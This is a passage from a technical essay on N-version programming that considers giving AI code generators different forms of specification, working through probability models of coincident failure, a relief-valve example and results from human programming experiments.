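# Giving AI design generators different forms of specification to reduce shared faults

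## Multiple versions, shared faults and the four forms of specification

N-version programming is a way to build a computer system that keeps working, or at least stops safely, despite mistakes in its software. Separate teams each write a complete program for the same job. The system runs all of these programs, called versions, on the same inputs and compares their outputs, so that a mistake in one version shows up as a disagreement with the others. Engineers have used the method in airliner flight control computers, railway signalling and nuclear reactor shutdown systems.

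The protection disappears when several versions contain the same mistake. Separate teams can make the same mistake for many reasons, and an especially direct one is that they all work from the same unclear or incorrect document. This suggests varying the document as well as the team. AI systems can now write whole programs, so one could work from prose, a second from a mathematical formula, a third from a set of tests and a fourth from an existing program whose behaviour it has to match. This might remove some shared mistakes but leave the worst of them, because all four specifications derive from a single statement of what the system must do, which may itself be wrong.

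### Separate development, voting and comparison

Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, traces the idea of using multiple versions to an 1834 article on Charles Babbage's calculating engine. In it, Dionysius Lardner recommended giving the same computation to separate "computers" (people, at that date), preferably using different methods. Chen and Avizienis developed the modern form at the University of California, Los Angeles, where work began in 1975 under the name "redundant programming". They defined it as having separate groups produce two or more functionally equivalent programs from the same initial specification, and conjectured that working separately would greatly reduce the chance of identical faults. Experiments contradicted the much stronger assumption that versions fail statistically independently of one another, as Bishop (1995) recounts in *Review of Software Design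 Diversity*.

In the procedure Avizienis describes, the programming teams may not talk to each other. A coordinating team writes the specification, answers questions in writing and keeps every message. If two versions later have related faults, someone can search the record for the "fault leak", which might be a casual conversation, a flaw in a manual that both teams used, or a faulty compiler.

With three versions, the system can take a majority vote. At points fixed in advance, a small decision program collects the three outputs and passes on the value on which at least two agree. For numerical outputs, the designers also set a tolerance, since two correct programs may differ in the last decimal place. With only two versions, a disagreement shows that one is wrong but not which, so the system goes to a safe state, for instance by shutting the reactor down. This works only where a safe state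 exists, and an aircraft in mid-flight has no safe state as simple as shutting down.

Bishop compares the two arrangements using the probability *p* that a version contains no fault. A group of three masks every fault if at least two of its members are fault-free, which has probability $p^3 + 3p^2(1-p) = p^2(3-2p)$. A pair is unsafe only if both members are faulty, so it is safe with probability $1-(1-p)^2$. At *p* = 0.9, this gives about 97% for the three and 99% for the pair. The calculation is pessimistic in assuming that any two faulty versions defeat the vote, since their faults may be quite different. It also assumes that faults occur independently in each version, which would not hold if a common specification contained an error. To achieve its higher figure, the pair must shut down at every disagreement, including those where the version in control was right.

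### Faults, failures and why copies do not help

A relief valve controller can illustrate these terms. The valve lets fluid out of a vessel before the pressure can damage it. Suppose the controller's requirement is "Open the relief valve when pressure exceeds 80 bar for three readings."

A *fault* is a defect in a program or specification, such as a threshold of 800 where the programmer meant 80. A *failure* is a wrong output on a particular input, such as keeping the valve shut when the pressure reads 81, 82 and 83 bar. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues call a fault dormant until it causes an error in the system's state. A program can carry a dormant fault for years. They also write that a system may fail either because it departs from its specification or because the specification did not adequately describe what the system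 was for. In the second case, a program that follows its specification exactly can still let the vessel burst.

Software faults are systematic. In *Modeling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) explain that if a program has failed once on some input, it will fail on that input every time until someone removes the fault. They therefore suggest thinking of a fault as the set of inputs on which the program would start to behave correctly if a programmer repaired the defect. An input here has to include the history, so for the valve it is the whole recent series of readings.

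A *coincident failure* occurs when two or more versions fail on the same input. A *shared fault*, meaning the same or an equivalent defect in both versions, will produce one, but so can two unrelated faults that are triggered by some of the same inputs. For example, if version A has the threshold of 800 and version B waits for four high readings instead of three, both wrongly keep the valve shut on the readings 81, 82, 83. The valve has only two positions, so two versions that are both wrong must agree. A system that compares two versions would then detect no error, and in a group of three the two wrong versions would outvote the correct one. If the output were a number, the two wrong answers might differ, and the system could detect the disagreement.

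Running several copies of one program gives no protection against faults in its design. Copying works against physical faults because a broken wire in one unit has little bearing on the wires in the next. But as Avizienis points out, copying software also copies its dormant faults. This happened on the first Ariane 5 rocket, which veered off its path and broke up about 40 seconds into the flight sequence on 4 June 1996. It carried two inertial reference systems, which measure a launcher's attitude and movement, one active and one on standby. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the two had identical hardware and software. Neither had a physical fault, but an unprotected conversion of a floating-point number to an integer raised an error in both, and both switched themselves off.

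A second unit with separately written software might have saved the rocket if its programmers had protected that conversion. But they would have worked from the same specification, in which the Board found two faults. The project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory data out of the requirements, and the specification required the processor to shut down after any exception (an error that the program detects while running). Programmers who followed it would have built in the same shutdown and made the same wrong assumptions about the flight.

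### The case for more than one specification

Avizienis calls the specification the "hard core" of the approach and warns that inconsistencies, ambiguities and omissions in it are likely to bias otherwise independent teams toward related faults. He also wants specifications to omit hints about *how* to approach the solution. Ordinary specifications tend to include such hints along with *what* the program must do, and each one pushes the teams toward the same design.

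The project can also require the versions to differ. Avizienis lists differences in the training and location of the staff, the algorithms, the programming languages, the development tools and the testing methods. These all leave the versions with the same specification. He therefore describes the use of two or more distinct specifications, derived from the same user requirements, as "the limiting case of required diversity". He expects the specifications to provide a check on one another before anyone writes a program, and to give the programmers different starting points. The check would be worth having even if the different starting points brought no benefit.

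Bishop, however, considers it uncertain whether diverse specifications do much against common design faults, and he sees a risk that the specifications will not be equivalent. In practice, he writes, a project would use a single good specification method unless someone could show mathematically that the alternatives were equivalent. Taken strictly, this condition rules out the four forms, because nobody can prove a paragraph of English equivalent to anything until it has been turned into logic, and a finite set of tests is never equivalent to a rule that covers every input. Using the four forms can therefore be justified only if some mismatch is tolerable and the disagreements it causes are informative more often than they are a nuisance.

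Cost was the other objection, and it has weakened. Hickey (2026), in *Jas*, argues that the expense of writing everything several times largely ended the method's first period of use, and that AI changes this. Working with an AI assistant, he built five implementations of a drawing program in about 120 evening hours. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, also start from the observation that many versions are now easy to generate. They varied the coding agent, the underlying model and the programming language. However, each project used a single specification for all its versions, so neither reaches Avizienis's limiting case.

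### One requirement in four forms

The essay *A sufficiently comprehensive spec is not (necessarily) code* offers a way to compare the forms by matching each specification to a set of possible programs, which is smaller when the specification is more precise.

The prose sentence about the relief valve allows many different controllers. It fixes the threshold, the unit, the number of readings and the action, but it does not specify how to build the controller. It also leaves out whether the three readings must be consecutive, how soon the valve must open, what should happen if the sensor skips a reading, and when, if ever, the valve should close again. Whether the valve must close depends on the meaning of "when". *How Do Practitioners Interpret Conditionals in Requirements?* (2021) sets out the two logical interpretations of such a sentence. If three high readings are only a sufficient condition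 for opening the valve, a valve that stays open all day complies. If they are both sufficient and necessary, the valve must close once the condition no longer holds.

Anyone who writes the requirement as a formula has to choose. Let $p_t$ be the reading at step *t*, counting from 1. One possible translation is:

$\text{open}_t \iff (p_t > 80) \land (p_{t-1} > 80) \land (p_{t-2} > 80), \quad \text{for every } t \geq 3$

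In words, the valve is open at a given step if and only if the reading at that step and the two before it are all above 80. The readings must now be consecutive, and the valve opens at once and shuts at the first reading of 80 or below. Fuchs (1992), in *Specifications Are (Preferably) Executable*, gives the usual argument for this form: a formal language has an exact meaning, so its user must state every detail explicitly, and gaps become easier to find. Gaps can still remain, however. The formula above does not cover the first two readings after the controller starts, which is easy to miss. The formula gives little indication of how to write the program, although a programmer who sees $p_{t-1}$ and $p_{t-2}$ will probably think of storing the last two readings.

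Translating a requirement into a precise formula can also introduce errors. *Formal Requirements Elicitation with FRET*, by Giannakopoulou, Pressburger and colleagues, describes a NASA tool that translates requirements written in a restricted kind of English into temporal logic, which has operators for notions such as "always" and "eventually". Users can simulate the formula to check that it captures what they meant. In the tool's language, as *Monitoring ROS2* (2022) explains, the condition persisted(n, p) requires p to hold now and at the n steps before, or n + 1 steps in all. Three readings above 80 are therefore persisted(2, pressure > 80), and a translator who copies the "three" from the sentence would require four. If the writer gives no timing, the default is "eventually", according to *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (2025).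 The valve sentence gives none, so a controller that opened the valve an hour later would satisfy the resulting formula.

The third form is a test suite, a finite list of inputs with the outputs they require:

| Readings (bar) | Valve after the last reading | What the test settles |
|---|---|---|
| 79, 79, 79 | shut | The valve may not simply stand open |
| 81, 82, 83 | open | Three high readings are enough |
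| 81, 82, 80 | shut | Exactly 80 does not count |
| 81, 79, 82, 83 | shut | The high readings must be consecutive |

Each line is definite and gives no hint about method. But the tests leave the cases between them unspecified, so a generator that works from tests alone has to guess the underlying rule. No test continues after the valve has opened, so a version that never closes it again passes. A version that rounds every reading to a whole number of bar also passes, although it wrongly keeps the valve shut at a steady 80.4.

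The last form is a reference model, here a few lines of code whose behaviour the new version must match:

```
count = 0
for each new reading p:
    if p > 80:
        count = count + 1
    else:
        count = 0
    valve_open = (count >= 3)
```

This form determines the behaviour in every case, including cases nobody considered. The valve is shut for the first two readings. In most programming languages a comparison with an invalid number is false, so if the sensor drops out for one reading, the count returns to zero. A sensor that dropped out at every third reading would therefore keep the valve shut forever, and the code does not show whether anyone intended this. *Implementations as Formal Specifications*, a set of course notes from Northeastern University, explains that an implementation that serves as its own specification is correct by definition, and its accidental features become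 as mandatory as its essential ones. The notes give an example from early Windows, where programmers found by experiment that a system call left its result in two places, one of them by accident. Some relied on the accidental location, and Microsoft had to preserve that behaviour where the application was important enough.

The code also reveals a method, which is to count consecutive high readings. Fuchs reports Hayes and Jones's objection that executable specifications tempt programmers to follow the specification's algorithm, and replies that a sufficiently declarative language avoids most of this. His reply does not help with an ordinary program like the one above. A version might copy the counter into a small controller and store it in eight bits. The counter would then roll over to zero at the 256th high reading in a row, and the valve would shut during the emergency. A version that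 stores the last few readings instead cannot have that fault. A hint about method can therefore become a shared fault even though the reference code is sound.

### From the need to the version

The documents and programs form a chain:

```
need: the vessel must not burst
  |
upstream requirement: "Open the relief valve when ..."
  |
  |-- translation --> prose            --> generator --> version A
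  |-- translation --> formula          --> generator --> version B
  |-- translation --> test suite       --> generator --> version C
  |-- translation --> reference model  --> generator --> version D
```

The *upstream requirement* is the statement from which people or AI models derive every other document. The *translation step* turns it into one of the four forms (for prose, this may just mean copying it). A *generator* is the AI model or coding agent that produces a version from the result.

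| Where the mistake enters | An example | Versions it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream requirement | The vessel is safe only up to 60 bar | All |
| Translation step | persisted(3, ...) in place of persisted(2, ...) | One, if the translators work separately |
| Specification form | No test covers closing the valve | One |
| Generator | A habit of using eight-bit counters | Every version from that model, perhaps from related models too |
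| Single version | A slip in one run, "at least 80" for "above 80" | One |

In the classical arrangement there is one translation and one specification, and a mistake in either reaches every version. Using four forms can confine a mistake to the versions built from one form, but only if the project keeps the translations and specifications independent. If one engineer or one model performs all four translations, a misreading of "three readings" can enter all four forms. If someone produces the expected test outputs by running the reference code, those two forms are no longer independent. The choice of generators needs the same care, since Ron and colleagues list common training data and overlapping model families as possible sources of dependence between their versions. Four translations also create more opportunities for mistakes, so the versions may well have more faults in total even if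 they share fewer.

Every translator must work from the same upstream requirement, but its gaps and errors have different effects. Translators may fill a gap differently. If one decides that the valve closes when the pressure falls and another that it stays open until an operator resets it, their versions will disagree the first time the pressure falls, and an engineer can trace the disagreement to the missing sentence. A definite error produces no such disagreement. If the vessel is unsafe above 60 bar but the requirement gives the limit as 80, careful translators will write 80 in all four specifications, and at 70 bar all four versions will keep the valve shut.

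Outside the chain, the versions may also share one pressure sensor, and they all send their outputs to one decision program. Avizienis considered building several versions of the decision program too, but thought it might be more practical to keep the program simple, verify a single version and move most of it into hardware.

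## What probability theory says varied specifications can and cannot change

If two versions each fail on one input in a thousand and their failures are statistically independent, both will fail on one input in a million. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) explained why multiplying the failure rates usually underestimates how often both versions fail, even when the two teams have never communicated. Its reasoning, which Littlewood and Miller extended four years later, also makes it fairly clear what a second form of specification must change to help.

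### Two versions from one process

Eckhardt and Lee treat writing a program as a random draw from all the programs that a development process could have produced. The process includes everything that shapes the program, such as the specification, the tools and the programmer. For each input *x*, $t(x)$ is the probability that a program drawn this way fails on *x*. They called this function the intensity of coincident errors, and later writers call it the *difficulty function*. Littlewood and colleagues give a toy case with four possible programs. Two of them, produced with probabilities 0.2 and 0.4, fail on a certain input, so the difficulty of that input is 0.6.

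Now draw two programs separately from the same process. On a given input *x*, both fail with probability $t(x) \times t(x)$. Nobody knows which input will come next, so the figure for the system is the average of this over all inputs, weighted by how often each one occurs. Writing E for that average, a single version fails with probability $E[t]$ and two versions fail together with probability $E[t^2]$. The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, so:

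$P(\text{both fail}) = E[t^2] = (E[t])^2 + \text{Var}(t)$

The term $(E[t])^2$ is the result of multiplying the two versions' failure probabilities. The variance of *t* is never negative, and it is zero only if *t* has the same value on practically every input. So when some inputs are harder than others, the two versions fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

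Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing two coins under changing conditions. Each coin comes up tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under the other, and the two conditions are equally likely. Each coin shows tails half the time overall, but both show tails with probability $0.5 \times 0.16 + 0.5 \times 0.36 = 0.26$, which is higher than $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. The coins don't affect each other, but tails on one is evidence that the condition favours tails, just as one version's failure is evidence that the input is hard.

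The effect can be large. In one hypothetical population they analyse, the average version fails with probability 0.0002 and no input causes more than a tenth of the versions to fail. A majority vote there needs seventeen versions to bring the failure probability below one in a billion, whereas five would be enough if the versions failed independently.

Some of the variation in difficulty comes from the required function itself, and no specification form can remove it. Bishop gives the example of an output that is "on" if any one of several conditions holds. A version that computes one condition wrongly produces a wrong output only when all the others are off, since otherwise the output is on anyway. Suppose the others are all off with probability $P_0$, and two versions contain unrelated internal errors that occur at rates *a* and *b*. The versions then fail with probabilities $aP_0$ and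 $bP_0$, and fail together with probability $abP_0$. If their failures were independent, they would fail together with probability $abP_0^2$, so coincident failures are $1/P_0$ times as common as independence predicts. If the other conditions are all off a tenth of the time, that is a factor of ten, even though the programmers made different mistakes.

### Two versions from different processes

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the two versions come from different processes, each with its own difficulty function. Say that process A gives its generator prose and process B gives its generator a formula. On a given input, separately produced versions both fail with probability $t_A(x) \times t_B(x)$. Averaging over inputs, and using the definition of covariance, gives:

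$P(\text{both fail}) = E[t_A\,t_B] = E[t_A]\,E[t_B] + \text{Cov}(t_A, t_B)$

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for A tend to be hard for B. It is negative if they tend to be easy for B, and the pair then fails together less often than it would if the failures were independent. The single-process result is the special case where $t_A$ and $t_B$ are the same function, so the covariance becomes a variance.

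A mixed pair has an advantage even when the covariance is positive. Since $(t_A - t_B)^2$ can never be negative, a little algebra gives:

$E[t_A\,t_B] \le \tfrac{1}{2}\left(E[t_A^2] + E[t_B^2]\right)$

The mixed pair is therefore at least as good as the average of a prose pair and a formula pair. A project with no reason to expect one of those two pairs to beat the other should use one version of each form. Littlewood and Miller proved the inequality for developments isolated from each other. Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When Does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, showed that it still holds when the same random events affect both developments. Littlewood and Miller also proved that, all else being equal, a system that fails only if all its versions fail should spread them as evenly as possible over the available methods. For example, five versions from three methods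 should be split two, two and one.

A new form of specification improves on a second copy of the same form only if it changes which inputs are hard. Making the specification, or even the resulting programs, look different is not enough. If generators working from the formula still tend to fail on exactly the same inputs as generators working from prose, the covariance is as large as the old variance and the project has gained nothing. Littlewood and colleagues recommend choosing methods that are equally good on average but strong on different classes of input. They admit that developers seldom know enough to do this. Developers who do know a method's weaknesses tend to know which mistakes people make with it, but not how often those mistakes cause failures in use.

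Negative covariance has at least one clear mechanism. Bishop describes pairs of faults in a reactor protection experiment where one program, when wrong, always gave a 1 and the other always gave a 0. The correct answer cannot be both 0 and 1, so the two could never be wrong at the same time. But Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming a negative covariance for a real system in advance. Littlewood and Miller calculated correlations from experimental data and found a positive one in one set of programs and a negative one in another, which the review calls rather contrived.

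### An example with numbers

The following figures are invented to illustrate the formulas and do not come from any measurement. Suppose that versions written from prose fail with probability 0.001 on 99% of inputs and with probability 0.3 on the remaining 1%. A single version then fails with probability $0.99 \times 0.001 + 0.01 \times 0.3 = 0.00399$, or about 0.4%. If two versions failed independently, they would fail together with probability $0.00399^2$, about $1.6 \times 10^{-5}$. The actual figure for two prose versions is

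$E[t^2] = 0.99 \times 0.001^2 + 0.01 \times 0.3^2 \approx 9.0 \times 10^{-4}$

which is more than fifty times higher. Almost all of it comes from the hard 1%. Another way to see this is to ask what happens to the second version once the first has failed. Its chance of failing rises from 0.4% to about 23%, because three quarters of all failures happen on the hard inputs.

Suppose next that versions written from a formula are just as unreliable overall, but that their hard 1% lies elsewhere. On each of the two hard regions one version fails with probability 0.3 and the other with probability 0.001. The joint failure probability is now

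$2 \times 0.01 \times 0.3 \times 0.001 + 0.98 \times 0.001^2 \approx 7.0 \times 10^{-6}$

This is 129 times lower than for two prose versions, and less than half what it would be if the versions failed independently. Neither form of specification produces better programs than the other, so the whole gain comes from which inputs the programs fail on.

The gain depends heavily on the hard regions being almost completely separate. If half of the inputs that are hard for prose are also hard for the formula, the joint probability is about $4.5 \times 10^{-4}$, only a twofold gain. If only a tenth are hard for both, the gain is about ninefold. A form of specification that removes most of the shared difficulty can therefore leave most of the possible improvement unrealised.

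A second form of specification can reduce correlation and still not help if the versions generated from it are too unreliable. If versions generated from a short test suite fail with probability 0.25 on every input, their covariance with the prose versions is zero, so the failures are independent. But a prose version and a test-derived version fail together with probability $0.00399 \times 0.25$, about $1.0 \times 10^{-3}$, which is slightly worse than two prose versions.

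A majority vote among three versions can fail when two or more of them fail together. The probability of this is about $2.2 \times 10^{-3}$ with three prose versions and about $2.1 \times 10^{-5}$, roughly a hundred times smaller, with three forms whose hard regions are all separate. However, Littlewood and colleagues warn that one can construct cases in which using different methods makes a two-out-of-three vote worse. For example, inputs might fall into three equally common groups, with prose versions always failing on groups 1 and 2, formula versions on groups 2 and 3, and test-derived versions on groups 1 and 3. A vote among three prose versions then fails on two groups, while a vote with one version of each form fails on all three, because two of its versions are wrong in every group. The same mixture would be excellent in a system that stops at any disagreement, since its three versions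 never all fail together.

### An error in the upstream requirement

Now suppose that the upstream requirement is wrong on 0.1% of inputs, spread evenly over easy and hard ones. Every version that follows its specification fails on these inputs. Their difficulty is therefore 1 for prose, for the formula and for any other form that someone translates correctly from the same requirement. If the joint failure probability was *J* before, it becomes $0.001 + 0.999J$:

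| Pair of versions | Correct requirement | Requirement wrong on 0.1% of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Same form | $9.0 \times 10^{-4}$ | $1.90 \times 10^{-3}$ |
| Two forms, half of the hard inputs shared | $4.5 \times 10^{-4}$ | $1.45 \times 10^{-3}$ |
| Two forms, a tenth of the hard inputs shared | $9.6 \times 10^{-5}$ | $1.10 \times 10^{-3}$ |
| Two forms, no hard inputs shared | $7.0 \times 10^{-6}$ | $1.01 \times 10^{-3}$ |

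The 129-fold gain has shrunk to 1.9-fold. A better choice of second form would hardly raise the gain, because the joint failure probability cannot fall below 0.001 however well the versions perform on other inputs. To keep even a tenfold gain in this example, the requirement would have to be wrong on no more than about one input in 11,000.

Adding versions does not lower this floor. Eckhardt and Lee showed that as the number of versions from one process grows without limit, a majority vote becomes right on every input with a difficulty below 0.5 and wrong on every input with a difficulty above 0.5. At exactly 0.5, it is right half the time. Inputs for which the requirement is wrong have a difficulty of 1, so the vote fails on them however many versions there are. On inputs with a difficulty of, say, 0.6, each additional pair of versions makes the vote more likely to be wrong.

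Popov and Strigini (2001), in *The Reliability of Diverse Systems*, reach a similar limit by counting faults instead of inputs. They imagine a fixed list of possible faults. Fault *i* appears in a version with probability $p_i$, and if it is present it causes a failure with probability $q_i$ each time the system has to respond. They assume that no two faults affect the same inputs. A single version then fails with average probability $\sum p_i q_i$. Two separately developed versions from the same process both contain fault *i* with probability $p_i^2$, so:

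$\sum p_i^2 q_i \;\le\; p_{\max} \sum p_i q_i$

where $p_{\max}$ is the probability of the likeliest fault. If no fault appears in more than a tenth of versions, a pair is on average at least ten times as reliable as a single version. This is a modest promise compared with independence, but an assessor can make it without knowing the whole difficulty function. An upstream error is a fault with $p_i = 1$, and the inequality then promises nothing. The pair may still gain on its other faults. In the example above, the best mixed pair is about five times as reliable as a single version even with the faulty requirement.

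Better generators would make the floor more important. Suppose that AI models improve until every difficulty in the example is a tenth of what it was, while the requirement stays wrong on 0.1% of inputs. Two prose versions then fail together with probability 0.001009, and the best mixed pair with probability 0.00100007, so varying the form reduces the probability of joint failure by less than 1%. A project with excellent generators and an unchecked requirement has little to gain from using four specification forms, unless the work of producing them exposes the error in the requirement.

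The usual measurements also miss such an error. A difficulty function depends on the *oracle*, which is whatever decides whether an output is correct in an experiment. Littlewood and colleagues leave that decision outside their model, noting that it typically needs a sufficiently complete specification of the intended behaviour. If the oracle comes from the same faulty requirement, it will mark the dangerous outputs as correct, and the measured difficulty will be near 0 where the true value is 1. For the relief valve with a limit of 80 bar instead of 60, every version would pass at 70 bar. Comparing the versions in operation would not reveal the error either, since they would all give the same wrong output.

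### Ambiguity and the shared translator

An ambiguous clause differs from a wrong one because its readers may interpret it differently. Suppose, again only for illustration, that a clause has one correct and one incorrect reading, and that anyone who translates it picks the incorrect one with probability 0.3. If separate translators prepare the specifications for two versions, and their readings are independent, both versions contain the misreading with probability $0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.09$. If one translator settles the clause for both, the probability is 0.3, even if the two specifications have different forms and go to different generators.

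Salako and Strigini provide the general theory behind this calculation. The earlier models assume that nothing random affects both developments at once. They add *common influences*, which are uncertain events that affect both, and their examples include the wording of the specification, errors in it and later clarifications. The formula gains a third term:

$P(\text{both fail}) = E[t_A]\,E[t_B] + \text{Cov}(t_A, t_B) + E\left[\text{Cov}_S(t_A, t_B \mid x)\right]$

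The subscript *S* stands for the shared influences. For each input, the new covariance measures how much these influences move both difficulties in the same direction, and the outer E averages the result over inputs. With a shared translator, and ignoring all other faults, an input that depends on the clause has difficulty 1 for both versions if the translator misreads the clause, and 0 for both otherwise. Because the two difficulties are always equal, their covariance is the variance of either one, $0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.21$, which is the difference between 0.09 and 0.3.

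They also prove that, for two otherwise identical processes, replacing a common influence with two independent ones of the same kind never makes the average pair worse. When the processes differ, as they do with two specification forms, this still holds if the influence never helps one version while harming the other. A misreading of the same clause usually harms both versions, so separate translators are the better choice. The theorem assumes that everything else stays the same, so it doesn't apply if the second translator is much less competent than the first.

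Unlike a single translator, separate translators also produce disagreements that engineers can investigate before the system goes into service. In the example, two translators disagree with probability 0.42 and four with probability of about 0.75. Voting is less effective than investigation here, because two or more of three separate translators still choose the wrong reading with probability 0.216, only slightly less than the original 0.3.

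The figure of 0.09 is probably optimistic, though, because some clauses are more misleading than others. Littlewood and colleagues point out that the mathematics of varying difficulty also applies to people making the same mistake on the same task. Suppose that translators misread a quarter of clauses with probability 0.9 and the rest with probability 0.1. The average is still 0.3, but two translators who never communicate both misread the same clause with probability $0.25 \times 0.81 + 0.75 \times 0.01 = 0.21$. Most of the benefit of separating them is lost. An ambiguity behaves almost like an upstream error if the wording strongly suggests the wrong meaning to everyone.

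A single requirement influences every version, so the same reasoning suggests that a project could lower the floor by replacing it with two statements of what the system must do, written by separate people from the original need. If each writer would make a certain error with probability 0.1, independently, the chance that the error reaches both versions falls from 0.1 to 0.01. Giving one requirement four forms does not reduce this chance. However, using two requirements would also produce many more disagreements between versions that don't result from anyone's mistake.

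### Which assumptions suit AI generators

The random draw is more realistic for AI than for people. A project hires two or three human teams once, and Littlewood and colleagues concluded that nobody could estimate the difficulty function for a new development. A generator can write hundreds of versions from one specification, and anyone with a sound oracle can then count how many fail on each input. In *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) requested 100 programs for each combination of model, programming language and temperature (a setting that controls how random a model's output is) and analysed them with both theorems, which to their knowledge nobody had done before. One could study specification forms the same way, by generating a hundred versions from prose and a hundred from a formula and calculating the covariance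 directly. This would readily identify the hard inputs but often miss easier ones, since an input with a difficulty of 0.001 will usually cause no failures among a hundred versions.

The assumption of separate draws is reasonable for repeated runs of one model if the runs share nothing random. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) looked for questions that a model tends to get right or wrong together. It found no such pattern when the model drew each answer independently, but did find one when all the answers in a pass shared a random seed or the same worked examples in the prompt. The shared seed and examples are common influences in Salako and Strigini's sense. A prompt template reused for all four specification forms could have a similar effect. A generator with its randomness turned off may produce nearly the same program every time, so a second version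 would add little.

Separate draws do not make the difficulty functions different. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measures the two effects separately, using small models that estimated numerical quantities. After subtracting the average error for each question and run, the researchers found almost no correlation between the remaining errors of two answers in the same team (between −0.010 and +0.032). But different models' average errors on each question had a correlation of 0.64 to 0.67, by measures that limit the influence of extreme values. Eckhardt and Lee described this pattern of independent draws and shared hard questions. The size of the correlation may not carry over to programming, since these models were estimating quantities.

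Shared training data is the most likely reason to doubt that AI versions are independent, but the theory can account for it and still assume that versions are drawn separately. Salako and Strigini discuss human developers who may have the same blind spots because they went to similar schools and read the same reference books. Their probability models represent these blind spots as inputs that are highly difficult for both teams. Two existing AI models with overlapping training data can be treated the same way. Because their training is over, each run can be an independent draw, but the common data makes $t_A$ and $t_B$ alike and the covariance large. For AI models that do not exist yet, the training data is still uncertain and counts as a common influence. In both cases, it is wrong to multiply the AI models' failure probabilities.

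Models from different developers may therefore have many of the same hard inputs. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and lists overlapping training data, similar fine-tuning and similar architecture as possible causes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors on multiple-choice questions. If the same is true of code, replacing weak generators with strong ones would improve each version but make the difficulty functions more similar.

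A correlation between versions does not prove that they share a cause such as training data. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found that versions failed together far more often than they would if their failures were independent. But their baseline treats all tests as equally likely to cause a failure, which is the constant difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee considered implausible. Programs by two unrelated programmers would also fail together more often than such a baseline predicts. Nogueira and colleagues recognise the problem and analyse ordinary tests and edge cases separately, but difficulty can still vary within each group. To find out whether a specification form helps, it is better to compare pairs from different forms with pairs from the same form, on the same inputs.

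Popov and Strigini's inequality needs more caution because, as they acknowledge, several of their assumptions are false, including that faults appear independently within a version and that no two faults affect the same inputs. A generator that misunderstands one clause may well write several faulty functions at once. Such dependence between faults does not change their result for the average, but it does affect their results for the spread around it, and they suggest treating faults that occur together as one larger fault. Estimating $p_{\max}$ is harder, because several different coding mistakes can cause failures on the same inputs. An assessor who counts each mistake separately will set $p_{\max}$ too low.

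Testing can create dependence after the versions exist. If a project uses the test suite as one of its four specification forms and then debugs the other three versions with the same suite, all four versions will share the gaps in that suite. Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, examine the trade-off between making versions more reliable and keeping them diverse. Salako and Strigini's theorem favours a separate suite for each version when the suites come from the same kind of process and are equally thorough. It does not favour skipping the shared tests, since the benefit of removing faults from every version may outweigh the loss of diversity.

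Salako and Strigini show that deliberate dependence between teams can be better than complete isolation if it makes the inputs that are harder for one team easier for the other. For instance, a manager might let two teams choose their algorithms freely but forbid them to choose the same one. This would be easy to try with AI, since whoever runs the project could identify the method in the first version and tell the second generator to use another. Only an experiment can show whether this would change which inputs are hard.

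## Experiments with human programming teams

Researchers have tested N-version programming with human programmers since the 1970s. In most of these experiments every team had the same specification, so the results show how often separately written programs fail together when little besides the programmers differs. A few experiments also varied the specification. These are the closest human precedent for giving AI generators four forms of specification. All of these experiments were small because of their cost. Now that AI models write programs cheaply, people have begun to run such experiments again, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes.

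### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, asked 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine to write the same program separately. The program, part of an imaginary anti-missile system, receives up to 100 points from a radar, checks them against fifteen geometric conditions (for instance, whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius) and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Programmers in an earlier experiment had run into ambiguities in the same problem, so Knight and Leveson rewrote the specification to remove them. They took questions only by electronic mail, and if a question revealed a general flaw in the specification, they sent the answer to everyone. Before they accepted a program, it had to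 pass its own set of 200 random tests, since a common set might have filtered out the same faults from every program.

Every program then ran on a million random inputs. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 results differed from those of the oracle, a twenty-eighth program that had already been through several million tests. Six programs never failed, and the average failure rate was about 0.0007. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of them. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. The excess is about 100 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

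The prediction of 126 assumes that no input is harder than another, so a difficulty function that varies from input to input could explain the excess. Consistent with this, the students gave surprisingly similar answers when Knight and Leveson asked them which parts of the problem had given them the most trouble.

Voting still helped in a follow-up described by Simcox (1988) in a survey for Britain's Civil Aviation Authority. The follow-up formed all 2,925 possible groups of three from the 27 versions. On average, two or more members of a group failed together with probability 0.0000367, about a nineteenth of a single version's failure rate. In 35% of these cases, at least two members agreed on the wrong result. Simcox puts the group failure rate three orders of magnitude above the rate expected if versions failed independently, but the versions' own failure rates imply a factor of about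 34.

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and about half of them involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can go wrong in borderline cases when the computer rounds. More than one student tested whether three points lie on a straight line by looking at the angle at one of them, and forgot that this angle may be either 0 or 180 degrees. This same misunderstanding made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program failed in all 37 of those cases.

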